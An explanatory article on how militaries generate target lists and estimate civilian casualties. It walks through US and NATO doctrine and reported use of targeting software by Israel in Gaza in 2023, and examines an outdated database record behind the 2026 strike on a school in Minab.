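# Automated target lists and automated civilian casualty estimates at high speed

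## How do militaries choose targets and estimate civilian harm, and what changes when software does both?

Before an air strike, military staff carry out target generation, which produces a list of people, buildings or sites proposed for attack. They also carry out collateral damage estimation (CDE), which predicts the harm a strike on a target would do to nearby civilians and civilian property. Trained analysts can do both with photographs, reference tables and a worksheet, but software now does a growing share. Programs sift intelligence to propose targets, and they check the area around a target for homes, schools and hospitals. Such programs are usually called decision support systems. They gather, rank or recommend, while a person formally decides.

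Israel's campaign in Gaza from October 2023 drew wide attention to the subject, as did the strikes on Iran in 2026. In both campaigns, hundreds or thousands of targets were proposed, approved or struck within days, and people had little time to check the targets or the casualty figures. Much of what outsiders know about the two campaigns comes from testimony and press reports of unpublished inquiries. The procedures for choosing targets and estimating civilian harm are better documented, because the United States has released an edition of its rulebook and NATO publishes its doctrine.

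Three rules of the law of armed conflict apply throughout. Distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify targets and spare civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage, but it sets no numerical threshold for "excessive".

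### One building through the targeting cycle

In a hypothetical case, analysts believe a militia assembles drones in a two-storey workshop at the edge of a town. A small apartment block stands on one side of the workshop, a grocery shop on another, and a school across the street. The joint targeting doctrine of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018), the most senior US officers, divides the process from idea to strike into six phases, which may overlap. NATO's cycle follows nearly the same steps.

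The commander first sets objectives, here an end to drone attacks on friendly bases. In the second phase, analysts study the militia's drone supply as a system, identify the parts it most depends on, and nominate the workshop. They open an electronic target folder, a set of linked pages that hold intelligence, plans and legal material under the building's identification number. Once the folder meets a minimum standard, the workshop goes on the candidate target list. NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, has a list of the same name for entities that nobody has yet validated.

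A proposed target may then be vetted and validated. Vetting checks that the intelligence behind the target is accurate and current, while validation checks that the target is lawful and serves the commander's aims. Under US doctrine, candidates go before a validation board or a similar body, but vetting by the intelligence agencies is optional. The commander asks for it when the risk of mistaking a building's function seems high, or when soldiers and civilians may share the site. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argue against vetting every target because the agencies would then have less time for the doubtful cases. An unfavourable reply from the agencies does not limit the commander's authority to strike.

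Reserving extra review for doubtful targets is a reasonable way to use scarce analysts, but it depends on someone suspecting a problem first. Nothing about the workshop looks doubtful, so it goes straight to validation. The board considers whether a militia drone workshop is a lawful and useful target, but relies on the target folder to establish that this building is one.

In the third phase, planners choose a weapon and a fuze, and analysts estimate the civilian harm. The commander then decides and assigns an aircraft. In the fifth phase, the operations centre and the crew plan the mission, confirm the identification again, check the building against the latest list of protected sites, and strike. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage, including any harm to civilians, and advise on whether to strike again. When a target appears suddenly, staff go through the same steps in less time, a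 process known in US doctrine as dynamic targeting. They may then know much less about the target when they attack it.

### The no-strike list

*No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), a Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction, contains the rules specific to the list of protected sites and the method for estimating casualties. NATO's doctrine cites a later edition, so some details may have changed.

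The no-strike list records places that US forces may not attack unless their status changes. The instruction sorts protected facilities into a more sensitive category, which includes embassies, places of worship, hospitals, schools, refugee camps and dams, and a less sensitive one, which includes housing, markets and most public utilities. Staff can start a list by querying a shared intelligence database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), for certain function codes. The core query returns schools and hospitals but not apartment blocks or shops, though a command may add them. In the example, the school is therefore on the list from the start, but the apartment block may not be, in which case an analyst has to find it in the imagery.

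Being on the no-strike list does not settle a site's legal status. In a reservation to an earlier edition of NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016), Germany stated that a site may be listed for policy reasons alone, so attacking a listed site is not always unlawful. A listed school can also lose its protection if fighters use it to store weapons. Staff then create a second database record with a "hostile" function code, and the regional commander takes the site off the list. If the site shows no sign of returning to civilian use within 12 months, the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend that commands arrange for the removal of the civilian record. Analysts are supposed to keep the removed entry under review, but in the meantime a planner who queries the database will find only the military record.

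### How the casualty estimate is built

The US method consists of five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects? Would a different weapon or method of attack spare them and still achieve the intended effect? If not, how many civilian casualties should the commander expect? Would the harm be excessive relative to the military advantage, or high enough that a more senior commander must decide?

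Analysts answer the middle questions in five levels. At the first level, they draw a line around the target and extend it outwards by a single "collateral effects radius", large enough for almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory. If nothing civilian is inside, the estimate is "low" and they stop. Otherwise, they move up a level and try to shrink the area with a smaller warhead, a fuze that delays the explosion until the bomb is underground or inside the building, or a different point of aim. People beyond the radius can still be harmed. For the first three levels, it marks the distance at which a standing, unprotected person in summer-weight uniform has less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound. At the fourth level, analysts use damage to buildings instead, because they assume civilians are indoors.

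Only the fifth level produces a number of people. For each building still inside the radius the analyst multiplies length by width by number of floors, and takes the share of that floor area within reach. A table gives the usual number of people per 1,000 square feet for that type of building, by day, by night and during special events. This is the occupancy estimate, the number of people believed to be in a building at the time of a strike. The last input is a casualty factor, which can only be 1.0 or 0.25. For buildings it is 1.0 if any part stands within the inner half of the radius and 0.25 if the building touches only the outer half. The formula is:

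casualties = (affected square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

Here is the calculation for the workshop's neighbours. Every number in it is invented.

| Building | Floor area (sq ft) | Share affected | People per 1,000 sq ft (day / night) | Casualty factor | Estimate (day / night) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment block | 4,800 | 0.50 | 1 / 3 | 1.0 | 2.4 / 7.2 |
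| School | 10,000 | 0.40 | 20 / 0 | 0.25 | 20 / 0 |
| Grocery shop | 1,000 | 1.00 | 8 / 1 | 0.25 | 2 / 0.25 |
| Total, rounded up | | | | | 25 / 8 |

The analyst compares the totals with a casualty threshold, the expected number of civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher approval or is refused. (The US worksheet counts casualties, a looser term than deaths.) Suppose the threshold is 10. The daytime figure of 25 exceeds it but the night figure of 8 does not, so the strike is rated "low" on the condition that it takes place at night. If both figures had exceeded 10, the decision would have gone to the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they had delegated it. The threshold in this system therefore mainly determines who decides whether to strike.

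The US military called this number the non-combatant casualty value and dropped it from doctrine in 2018, Defense Daily reported. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the publication that without such a value, nothing forces a conversation about acceptable civilian casualties. The Pentagon responded that its estimation process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method.

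The worksheet has rows for the apartment block, the school and the shop, but not for the workshop, which is the target. An analyst adds the target itself only if someone has classed it as "dual-use", meaning that it serves both military and civilian purposes. Otherwise, the analyst counts the people inside only where there is evidence of human shields. Suppose families live in the workshop building and its record says so. At the apartment block's night density and a casualty factor of 1.0, the building's 4,000 square feet would add 12 people. That one entry in the record would raise the night total from 8 to 20, twice the threshold.

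The estimate therefore depends on an identification that the estimating analyst did not make. Under the 2015 instruction, the analyst confirms that someone else has identified the target, and stops work if nobody has. A footnote in the instruction says that, according to feedback from operations, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give no figures for this, but it is consistent with *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), which draws on several thousand real incidents. Lewis and Ilachinski point out that a precision weapon does not protect civilians when its users have mistaken them for a military target. A casualty estimate has the same limitation. However carefully the analyst measures the neighbouring buildings, the method leaves out the target building, so it does not count civilians inside a building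 that was misidentified.

The method also deliberately leaves out passing cars and pedestrians whose presence nobody can predict, explosions set off by stored ammunition or fuel, and weapons that malfunction. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call estimates "perishable" and warn against treating them as an exact science. Imagery used for an estimate should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 with a waiver if nothing suggests change. According to a footnote, this limit does not apply to the database records, such as the entry that identifies a building as a workshop.

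When time is short, forward controllers or aircrew can make a rougher "field" estimate, usually by voice, which the instruction describes as a degraded mode with added risk. The Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out using an estimate as the sole reason to delay fire on a lawful target. CICDE (2014), the French joint doctrine centre, likewise presents the estimation method as an aid to decisions rather than a restrictive framework.

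### What software adds

Militaries were automating parts of this work before the current interest in AI. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) named two programs authorised for estimating collateral damage. Programs can now search a wider range of data, and a single system can carry out more of the steps.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a demonstration of a newer tool, the Collateral Concern Check, by Palantir, which also built the US military's data-fusion and targeting platform, the Maven Smart System. The tool searches a circle around a proposed target for schools, hospitals, housing and similar sites. The user sets the radius, chooses the data sets and decides how many times the check runs. The data always include the no-strike list, but its entries can be out of date,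 so Palantir wants to add phone locations, social media images and reports from aid groups. A companion program, Target Workbench, can use AI to identify civilians in such material, and the user confirms or rejects each finding. Palantir's engineers stressed that a person makes the targeting decision.

Such tools could improve the estimate. Lewis and Ilachinski suggest software that alerts the crew when extra people appear near a target, or that compares the imagery used for the estimate with newer images and flags changes, such as additional vehicles beside a house. Either would fill a known gap in the manual method.

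Software also appeals to militaries because it is fast. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that planners working against Islamic State in Syria in 2015 could wait more than 45 days for approval of a target. He blamed policy, particularly a demand for certainty that no civilian would be harmed, rather than a lack of technology. He would expect thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day in a war with China. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, sees a tension between such speed and thoroughly examining who lives around a target.

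How much care militaries still take at high speed depends a good deal on how the target list and the casualty estimate are connected. Two steps are coupled when they are linked so that an error or delay in one passes into the other. Here the coupling comes from shared data, automatic hand-over and a common rule.

### Three forms of coupling

Shared data is the oldest form. The no-strike list is stored in the MIDB, and the identification number on a US target folder comes from approved national databases of the same kind. If the militia moved out of the workshop two years ago and families moved in, but nobody updated the record, that one record puts the building on the target list, keeps it off the no-strike list and leaves it without a row on the casualty worksheet. US commands do compare the target list with the no-strike list for discrepancies, but this catches a building that appears on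 both lists, not one that is wrongly on only one. A second analyst may still be present but has only the first analyst's answer to look at, so the process loses the pause in which someone working from separate material asks what the building is.

With automatic hand-over, the output of one step starts the next. In the manual process, a targeting officer passes the workshop's folder to the estimation cell, where an analyst opens it, confirms that someone has identified the target, and draws the outline on a recent image. If a program instead runs the radius search as soon as the nomination appears, the workshop can reach the commander with "8, night only" already beside its name. The analyst's confirmation becomes a field that is already filled in, which removes a natural point at which somebody might have asked for vetting. It also removes the waiting time, which was not itself a check but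 allowed new information to arrive. Palantir's demonstration does not establish that any command works this way, since users choose when the checks run and what happens to the findings.

A common rule links the steps at the end by treating the estimate as permission. If the estimate is 8 civilian casualties and the limit is 10, the strike may go ahead. The commander no longer weighs whether this workshop is worth eight civilian casualties. The limit doesn't replace that judgment because it doesn't account for military advantage. It is 10 whether the militia builds fifty drones a week there or one. Official doctrine does not allow this shortcut. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the estimate as one input among many, and NATO requires a legal assessment before any engagement. Still, the US instruction comes close to the shortcut in places. Its fifth question asks whether the harm would be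 excessive and whether a higher command must decide, but the chapter on casualty analysis repeats only the part about higher command.

The number in such a rule is also a policy choice that commanders can change during a war, as the Israeli military reportedly did in Gaza, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Israel says that human analysts make the final decisions and that these decisions comply with the law.

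With all three forms in place, the outdated record puts the workshop on the list, the program attaches an estimate of 8, and the rule clears an attack at night, when the families are at home. According to the density table, about 12 people are in the building, but none of the figures the commander receives includes them.

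## How did the combined process work in Gaza in late 2023?

According to officers who took part and later spoke anonymously to journalists, Israeli intelligence staff used software in the first weeks of the war in Gaza to propose people and buildings as targets, to detect when a listed person had gone home, and to estimate how many civilians a bomb on that home would kill. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) confirm that they use software to help find targets, but reject most of what the officers said about its role.

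The most detailed account is *‘Lavender’*, by the journalist Yuval Abraham, which +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published in April 2024. Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had worked with the software during the war. In December 2024 The New York Times published an investigation drawing on more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped select or vet targets. Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* summarises the Times's findings. The Washington Post published a third investigation that month, based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people. Describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel, which helps explain the sources' anonymity. Because of that anonymity, readers cannot tell whether the three outlets spoke to some of the same officers.

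### A target bank that ran low

Before the war, the IDF kept a "target bank" of Hamas and Hezbollah sites and people, each with precise coordinates. According to The Washington Post, analysts had to confirm every entry with at least two independent sources and keep it up to date, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 targets in Gaza in a year, and that a new system produced 100 in a day during the 11-day war of May 2021.

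Kochavi was describing the work of a targets centre that relies on AI. Its best-known program, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), suggests sites such as tunnels and rocket launchers. It draws on hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted messages, satellite images and social media. One algorithm searched satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging. A former officer told The Washington Post that such tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. An analyst vets each suggestion, and a senior officer adds the approved ones to the target bank. Intelligence sources in *'A mass assassination factory'*, a November 2023 investigation by +972 Magazine, said the suggestions also included the private homes of suspected militants, many of them junior.

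The IDF said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or about 430 a day. It had hit about 1,500 in the 11-day war of 2021 and at most 6,231 in the 51-day war of 2014. Officers told +972 Magazine that the air force ran out of targets of military value in both earlier wars, when it was attacking 100 to 200 a day. Two people told The Washington Post that its target bank ran low again in 2023, and that the Gospel refilled it fast enough for the bombing to continue. The pace of the strikes therefore determined how many new targets analysts had to find. One officer in the targets centre said that staff worked from a checklist, had no time to study a target in depth, and felt judged by the number they produced.

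The IDF has itself publicised the system's speed. On 2 November 2023 it announced that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets in Gaza, but that figure does not show how many of those targets the software had suggested first.

### From a score to a house

Abraham's sources said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Its developers supplied data on known members, and the program looked for the same characteristics in the rest of the population. Three people told The Washington Post that a person's score could rise if they were in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed phone number or address, or appeared in Hamas files.

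The technique was probably "positive unlabeled learning", which the head of AI at Unit 8200, the Israeli signals intelligence unit, described in a February 2023 talk. The training data for this method contain some people already marked as members and a much larger number whose status is unknown, so there is no group of confirmed civilians to learn from. Human Rights Watch, which examined the talk in *Questions and Answers* (2024), believes it concerned Lavender or a tool with the same underlying technology.

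Someone has to choose a cut-off score above which a person becomes a target. Four of Abraham's sources said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. One of them, a senior officer whom Abraham calls B., said that this was the peak and that the number changed all the time, depending on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. When the definition was broad, the list began to include police officers and civil defence workers. On days when staff ran out of targets, B. said, they attacked at a lower cut-off. The cut-off should reflect how sure the army must be before it treats someone as a militant, but by B.'s account it also served to keep the air force supplied with targets.

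The reported error rate of 10 percent dates from about two weeks into the war, when intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and judged that Lavender had identified 90 percent of them correctly. The army then approved general use of the lists. Ten percent of 37,000 would be 3,700 people, but this is a rough guide, because the error rate will usually rise when a lower cut-off lets in weaker cases. The measured error rate also depended on who counted as Hamas. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. Even when the name was correct, the army could target the wrong man. B. said most of the mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or someone else, whom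 the army then bombed at home with his family.

Abraham's sources said that after the approval, officers no longer had to examine the intelligence behind the name of a suspected junior militant. They checked only that the target was a man, for instance by listening to his voice, because the armed wings have no women in their ranks. One officer, B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, but The Washington Post's sources said vetting a suggestion from the Gospel or Lavender took from three minutes to five hours.

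The two investigations agree more closely on how the rules loosened. Two people told The Washington Post that the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without any corroboration. Another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target be male. The intelligence reports that senior commanders received did not distinguish an algorithm's findings from an analyst's, which made it harder for them to ask for more corroboration.

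Officers then entered the names in tracking programs, including one called Where's Daddy?, and received an alert when a listed person entered his family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm further technical details. Abraham's sources said the army preferred to strike targets at home because its surveillance data could link nearly everyone in Gaza to a house. One source recalled adding about 1,200 names to the tracking system in a day, on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had fallen.

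Practice seems to have varied between units. The soldier who spoke to The Washington Post described a way to obtain live photographs of people inside their homes and use facial recognition to compare them with pictures of Hamas members. The matches appeared to be accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody was confirming that the men were still active in Hamas. None of Abraham's sources mentions this facial recognition check.

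### The fixed allowance

B. said that once he had checked that a target was male, he had permission to bomb, subject to an examination of collateral damage. In the routine he described, the casualty estimate was the only remaining condition for a strike.

The military called the casualty threshold a "collateral damage degree". One of +972 Magazine's sources said a general directive of "Collateral Damage 5" allowed officers to strike every target whose file listed five or fewer expected civilian deaths. Another source said that in earlier operations, a house with that rating was approved only if a senior commander was known to live there. The reported limits changed a good deal during the war.

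| Period and target | Civilians allowed per strike | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| 2014, senior militant | 1 | Tal Mimran, former IDF legal adviser, to The Washington Post |
| First weeks of the war, junior militant | up to 15 or up to 20 | Two officers, to Abraham |
| From 7 October 2023, wide range of military targets | up to 20 | The New York Times, through Reuters |
| Gaza war, low-level Hamas member | about 15 | The group Breaking the Silence, to The Washington Post |
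| After the first week, junior militant | 5, then higher again | B., to Abraham |
| From November 2023, low-level target | half the earlier limit | The New York Times, through Reuters |

The looser limit is among the better supported claims. Two newspapers and a human rights group give similar numbers, and the IDF acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but maintained that its methods were lawful. For comparison, Peter Gersten, a US general who helped run the campaign against Islamic State, said in 2021 that the American limit for a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero civilian casualties. He had needed special permission from the head of US Central Command to carry out a strike with 15 expected civilian casualties.

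The military accepted many more civilian deaths when the target was a senior commander. B. said officers expected to kill more than 100 civilians in the strike on a battalion commander in Shuja'iya on 2 December 2023. The New York Times reported that on a few occasions the high command approved strikes that put as many as 100 civilians at risk. It also described an attack on an Islamic Jihad commander who had escaped in 2014 because of a warning meant for civilians. This time the military gave no warning, and the strike killed 20 members of his extended family, according to The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7, fueling high death toll*.

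The fixed allowance is the common rule from the workshop example, in which the estimate serves as permission. Abraham's sources said it applied to all suspected junior militants regardless of age or military importance, and that nobody weighed the value of killing a particular man against the expected harm to the people around him. An officer identified as A. said the principle of proportionality did not exist in practice. A fixed number saved time, which the sources said helped speed up target production.

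The New York Times reported that a further change removed the daily limit on the total number of civilians that strikes could put at risk. Under a daily limit, each approved strike uses up part of a shared allowance, so commanders have some reason to consider which targets are worth using it on. With no daily limit, 100 strikes in a day could each endanger 20 civilians, 2,000 in total, and all be within the rules.

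### How the software counted the people in a house

Unlike the US worksheet, the estimate in Gaza had to cover the target building itself, because the target was often a man at home with his family.

In previous wars, Abraham's sources said, intelligence staff spent a lot of time verifying how many people were inside a house. After 7 October they largely relied on a program. It estimated how many people had lived in the house before the war, using the size of the building and a list of residents, then reduced that number by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly evacuated, which did not always give a whole number.

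One source said the model was "not connected to reality", because the people listed at an address before the war were often not the people sheltering there during the war. The source recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it. In earlier operations the army had watched homes to check the estimate, but it no longer did so. The source said the army knew such errors could occur and adopted the model because it was faster. B. said that in the first week officers "didn't really count people", because they could not tell who was at home.

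The other investigations support the general account but name different inputs. The New York Times described a "crude statistical model" that relied mainly on mobile phone use. Two people told The Washington Post that software combined phone signals with image recognition on drone footage. The sources may have worked on separate parts of one system, since phone data could supply the share of residents who had left. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found what may be some of the underlying data in the source code of the IDF's public evacuation website. The code listed the number of attacks in each of 620 blocks of Gaza, with population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not definitively confirm where the data came from or what the military used them for.

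Not everyone thinks the estimates were poor. Five sources told +972 Magazine in 2023 that the target file gave the likely number of civilian deaths before a strike, and one insisted that the army knew the exact number for every home. In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, written in mid-2024 for the British defence think tank RUSI, the analyst Noah Sylvia saw no reason to doubt the estimates' accuracy, given how sophisticated Israeli intelligence is. Sylvia's argument rests on what Israel was able to find out. The officers who criticised the model described what staff took the time to look up, and their testimony is better evidence of that. If Sylvia is right, commanders approved most of the civilian deaths knowingly, whereas on the critics' account they often did not know how many people they were about to kill.

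### The strike, and the next name

Three of Abraham's sources said that the army used only unguided bombs against junior targets, to save the more expensive ones. These bombs collapsed the whole house on everyone inside. If a junior target lived in a high-rise, the army would not attack him, because it did not want to use an expensive bomb that could destroy just one floor. By this account, the army chose the weapon by its price, not by the estimated harm to civilians.

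The IDF replied that the clear majority of its munitions are precision-guided, and that it considers nearby civilians when choosing a munition for each target. CNN reported a US intelligence estimate that about 45 percent of the munitions the air force had used in Gaza were unguided. Neither the reply nor the estimate shows which type of bomb hit the homes of junior militants.

An officer identified as C. said that when the estimate was too high, the attack did not go ahead and nobody minded, because the staff moved straight on to the next target and had "another 36,000 waiting". In the workshop example, the militia goes on making drones if the strike is refused, so the commander has a reason to look for another weapon or another hour, or to take the case to a superior. In Gaza, with tens of thousands of names in reserve, a refused strike barely slowed the campaign, and officers had little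 reason to look again at the house or the estimate.

A strike could come hours after the last sign of the target. One source understood that a man was at home at 8 p.m., but he had moved elsewhere with his family by the time the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were in the building. Three sources said they had witnessed another case in which the army bombed a family's home and the intended target was not there.

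After strikes on junior targets, the staff no longer carried out the usual damage assessment. Abraham's sources said the air force told them whether the building had been destroyed, but not whether the target had died or how many civilians had died with him. Without a record of the deaths, nobody could use the errors in one occupancy estimate to correct the next. Sylvia similarly argues that errors in the target lists will repeat if nobody feeds the results of strikes back into the models.

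The early steps may also have been less separate than doctrine assumes. *Beyond the Headlines* (Lieber Institute, 2024), by the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, describes a program called Fire Factory as combining target development and capabilities analysis, the second and third phases of the targeting cycle. In *Expedient or Reckless*, the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott regards this as a warning sign and argues that the people who look for targets should be separate from those who choose the weapons. A former military lawyer named Cox disagreed in a comment, writing that intelligence and operations staff work side by side for good reason and that separating them would put more civilians at risk. Elliott's objection is strongest if targets went into the program without a fresh review of the evidence, which he presents as a possibility rather than a finding.

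### How long it lasted

Abraham's sources said that by April 2024 the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets for strikes on homes, partly because of American pressure. By then, most homes in Gaza were also damaged or destroyed and nearly everyone had moved, which made the databases and tracking programs less useful. An officer identified as E. said the army stopped because it wanted to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon.

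The sources do not agree on dates. E. said the heavy bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two. Others said the army approved general use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and one said the full list went into the tracking systems some weeks later, when ground troops had entered Gaza. A. remembered the high casualty limit lasting for most of his service. Differences between units may explain some of the disagreement, but it is unclear from the testimony whether the whole chain ran for months or only for a few weeks.

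The New York Times reported that the military tightened the rules in November 2023, when it halved the limit for low-level targets, but that the rules were still far more permissive than before the war.

### The Israeli military's reply

The IDF told The Guardian in April 2024 that it has no artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It also rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

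The IDF states its position most fully in an article (IDF, 2024), last updated on 19 October 2026. It maintains that neither the Gospel nor Lavender can be the sole basis for identifying a target. It says a trained analyst must examine the evidence independently and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result. Operational commanders, not the analysts who found the target, then decide whether to strike. They must assess the military advantage and the expected civilian harm for each strike separately, using all reasonably available information. According to the IDF, the tools make analysis more accurate.

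Most of this describes what the procedures require, while the anonymous officers describe what their colleagues did in the weeks after a massacre. Elliott therefore thinks both accounts can be largely true. He suggests that the tools were built to help analysts and became a quick way to approve targets under the pressure of the war. The IDF's article does not give the review times or casualty limits needed for a comparison. Mimran has said that lawyers and commanders sometimes reject targets the software proposed and send them back, which is evidence that the later checks had some effect.

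The IDF denies using a system that predicts who is a terrorist, but in the 2023 talk, the officer from Unit 8200 described ranking people by how closely they resembled known militants and setting a threshold, and said that the army had used the tool in 2021. The officer also stressed that people make the final decisions. Together with the accounts of Lavender's scores that three people gave The Washington Post, the talk is fairly strong evidence that the army had such a tool, though not that officers approved its results in 20 seconds.

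Outside analysts have been more cautious than the headlines. In RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, an earlier commentary about the Gospel, Sylvia thought it unlikely that any army would trust a program to produce finished targets. He thought it more probable that software flagged areas of interest and people created the targets, and he wrote that military lawyers had to sign off on every one. By mid-2024 he had moved some way towards the officers' account, though he still held that nobody could fully verify it without access to the IDF's systems. He thought the number of strikes made it improbable that a lawyer had rigorously examined each one, and "more likely" that commanders relied on a fixed limit. In a 2025 article for IEMed, a Mediterranean policy institute, he described both programs as aids to creating target profiles, which staff then analyse before any strike.

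Cox, the former military lawyer, objected to relying on unnamed sources at all, because readers cannot judge how much those people knew or whether they were biased. The objection matters less for the casualty limits and most for claims that only one outlet or one officer has made, such as the 20-second check, the calculation from pre-war resident lists and the end of damage assessments for junior targets.

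Death counts offer a partial check that does not depend on the officers. The monitoring group Airwars counted 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* recounts that The New York Times used this count to show the effect of the new rules, because it was almost five times what the group had recorded in any comparable period elsewhere. The count is consistent with a much higher casualty limit, but it cannot show which of those strikes began with a name from Lavender or how many deaths the software had predicted.

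## How did an out-of-date record lead to the strike on a school in Minab in 2026?

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. At least 150 people died, most of them children. The building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader, and US target data still listed it as military. This is a real case of the workshop problem, in which a record is not updated after a building's occupants change.

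The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its findings. Satellite images, verified videos and archived web pages show how the building changed, and they strongly suggest that an American missile hit it. Most of what is known about what went wrong inside the US military comes from unnamed officials and people briefed on the inquiry.

### From naval base to school

The school was separated from the base in the 2010s. Air Force Times cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, in which a wall between the school and the IRGC compound appears between 2013 and 2016. The New York Times (2026) dated the separation to the same years. Its reporters also saw that the watchtowers near the building were gone, three public entrances had been added, a sports field had been painted on the asphalt, and the walls were blue and pink. It is unclear exactly when the school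 opened.

By 2026 the school was easy to find online. It was active on social media and had its own website. The Reuters article *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026) cited archived copies of that site, which place the school next to an IRGC compound. Reuters also found the school in Iranian business listings, according to the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

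The base was still in use, less than 100 yards from the school, and Iran's navy was a leading target of the US campaign. The mistake concerned one building on the block, so an analyst who looked at the block as a whole would have been right to see a military site.

### The 2019 note and the database

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst flagged the changes at the site in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the US military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. The Los Angeles Times uncovered this, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises its report. Staff reviewed the building several times over the years, but nobody updated its entry.

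The official database is the MIDB, which also stores the no-strike list. It dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, so when an analyst records a discovery somewhere else, the target's entry doesn't change until someone copies the information over. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to it. The problem extends beyond Iran. In the mid-2010s, some US target data for Syria were 10 or 20 years old.

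The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which oversees the MIDB, plans to replace it with an automated system called MARS, but is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, flagged long-standing deficiencies in 2020. MARS alone might not have prevented the strike, because an automated database can only take in what other systems send it, and someone would still have had to link MARS to the analyst's tool. When Bloomberg asked the DIA about the flaws and the delay, a spokesperson did not address them directly and pointed to the thorough work of the assigned analysts.

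Iran's navy had also been a low priority for the agency. According to The New York Times, the DIA had concentrated on Iran's missiles, and on China and North Korea. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI programme, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. He said he could barely find people to do the work in 2017. He still saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

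The age of the data does not fully explain the error. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, around the year the analyst spotted the changes. The wall had appeared by 2016, so the imagery should have shown a building cut off from the base. Either nobody looked closely at it, or the people who did were looking at a building labeled as military and saw what they expected to see.

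### The rush before 28 February

The naval compound was probably a deliberate target, the US military's term for one that planners choose in advance. Former military leaders told Albergotti that it would have been on a list the US has compiled over decades. US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters in charge of the war, maintains the list, and military lawyers examine it. The former leaders said the building would have come off the list if anyone had identified it as a school.

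In the weeks before the attack, planners added hundreds of locations to the target list, each with a large amount of intelligence, some of it several years old, according to a Washington Post report cited in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. It is unclear whether the school was one of these additions or had been on the list since the time when it was part of the base.

People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times that the entry reached CENTCOM with DIA "target coding" that marked the building as military, and that CENTCOM officers used the outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike. Several people could have caught the error. Intelligence officers are expected to update old DIA data with images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies and studies satellite photographs, and CENTCOM's officers are responsible for checking what they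 receive. In March, investigators did not yet know how the old data had reached CENTCOM or whether the DIA had newer information. Officials said staff sometimes do not verify such data in the opening days of a war.

Reviewers normally do a final check of targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, Albergotti's sources said, and can request a computer comparison of old and new satellite images if something looks odd. Nobody has established whether anyone requested one for Minab. The comparison could have exposed the error, but it took place only if a reviewer already suspected a problem, and a reviewer with outdated information had little reason to.

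CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it requested formal vetting, which is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip that step for the first day of a new campaign.

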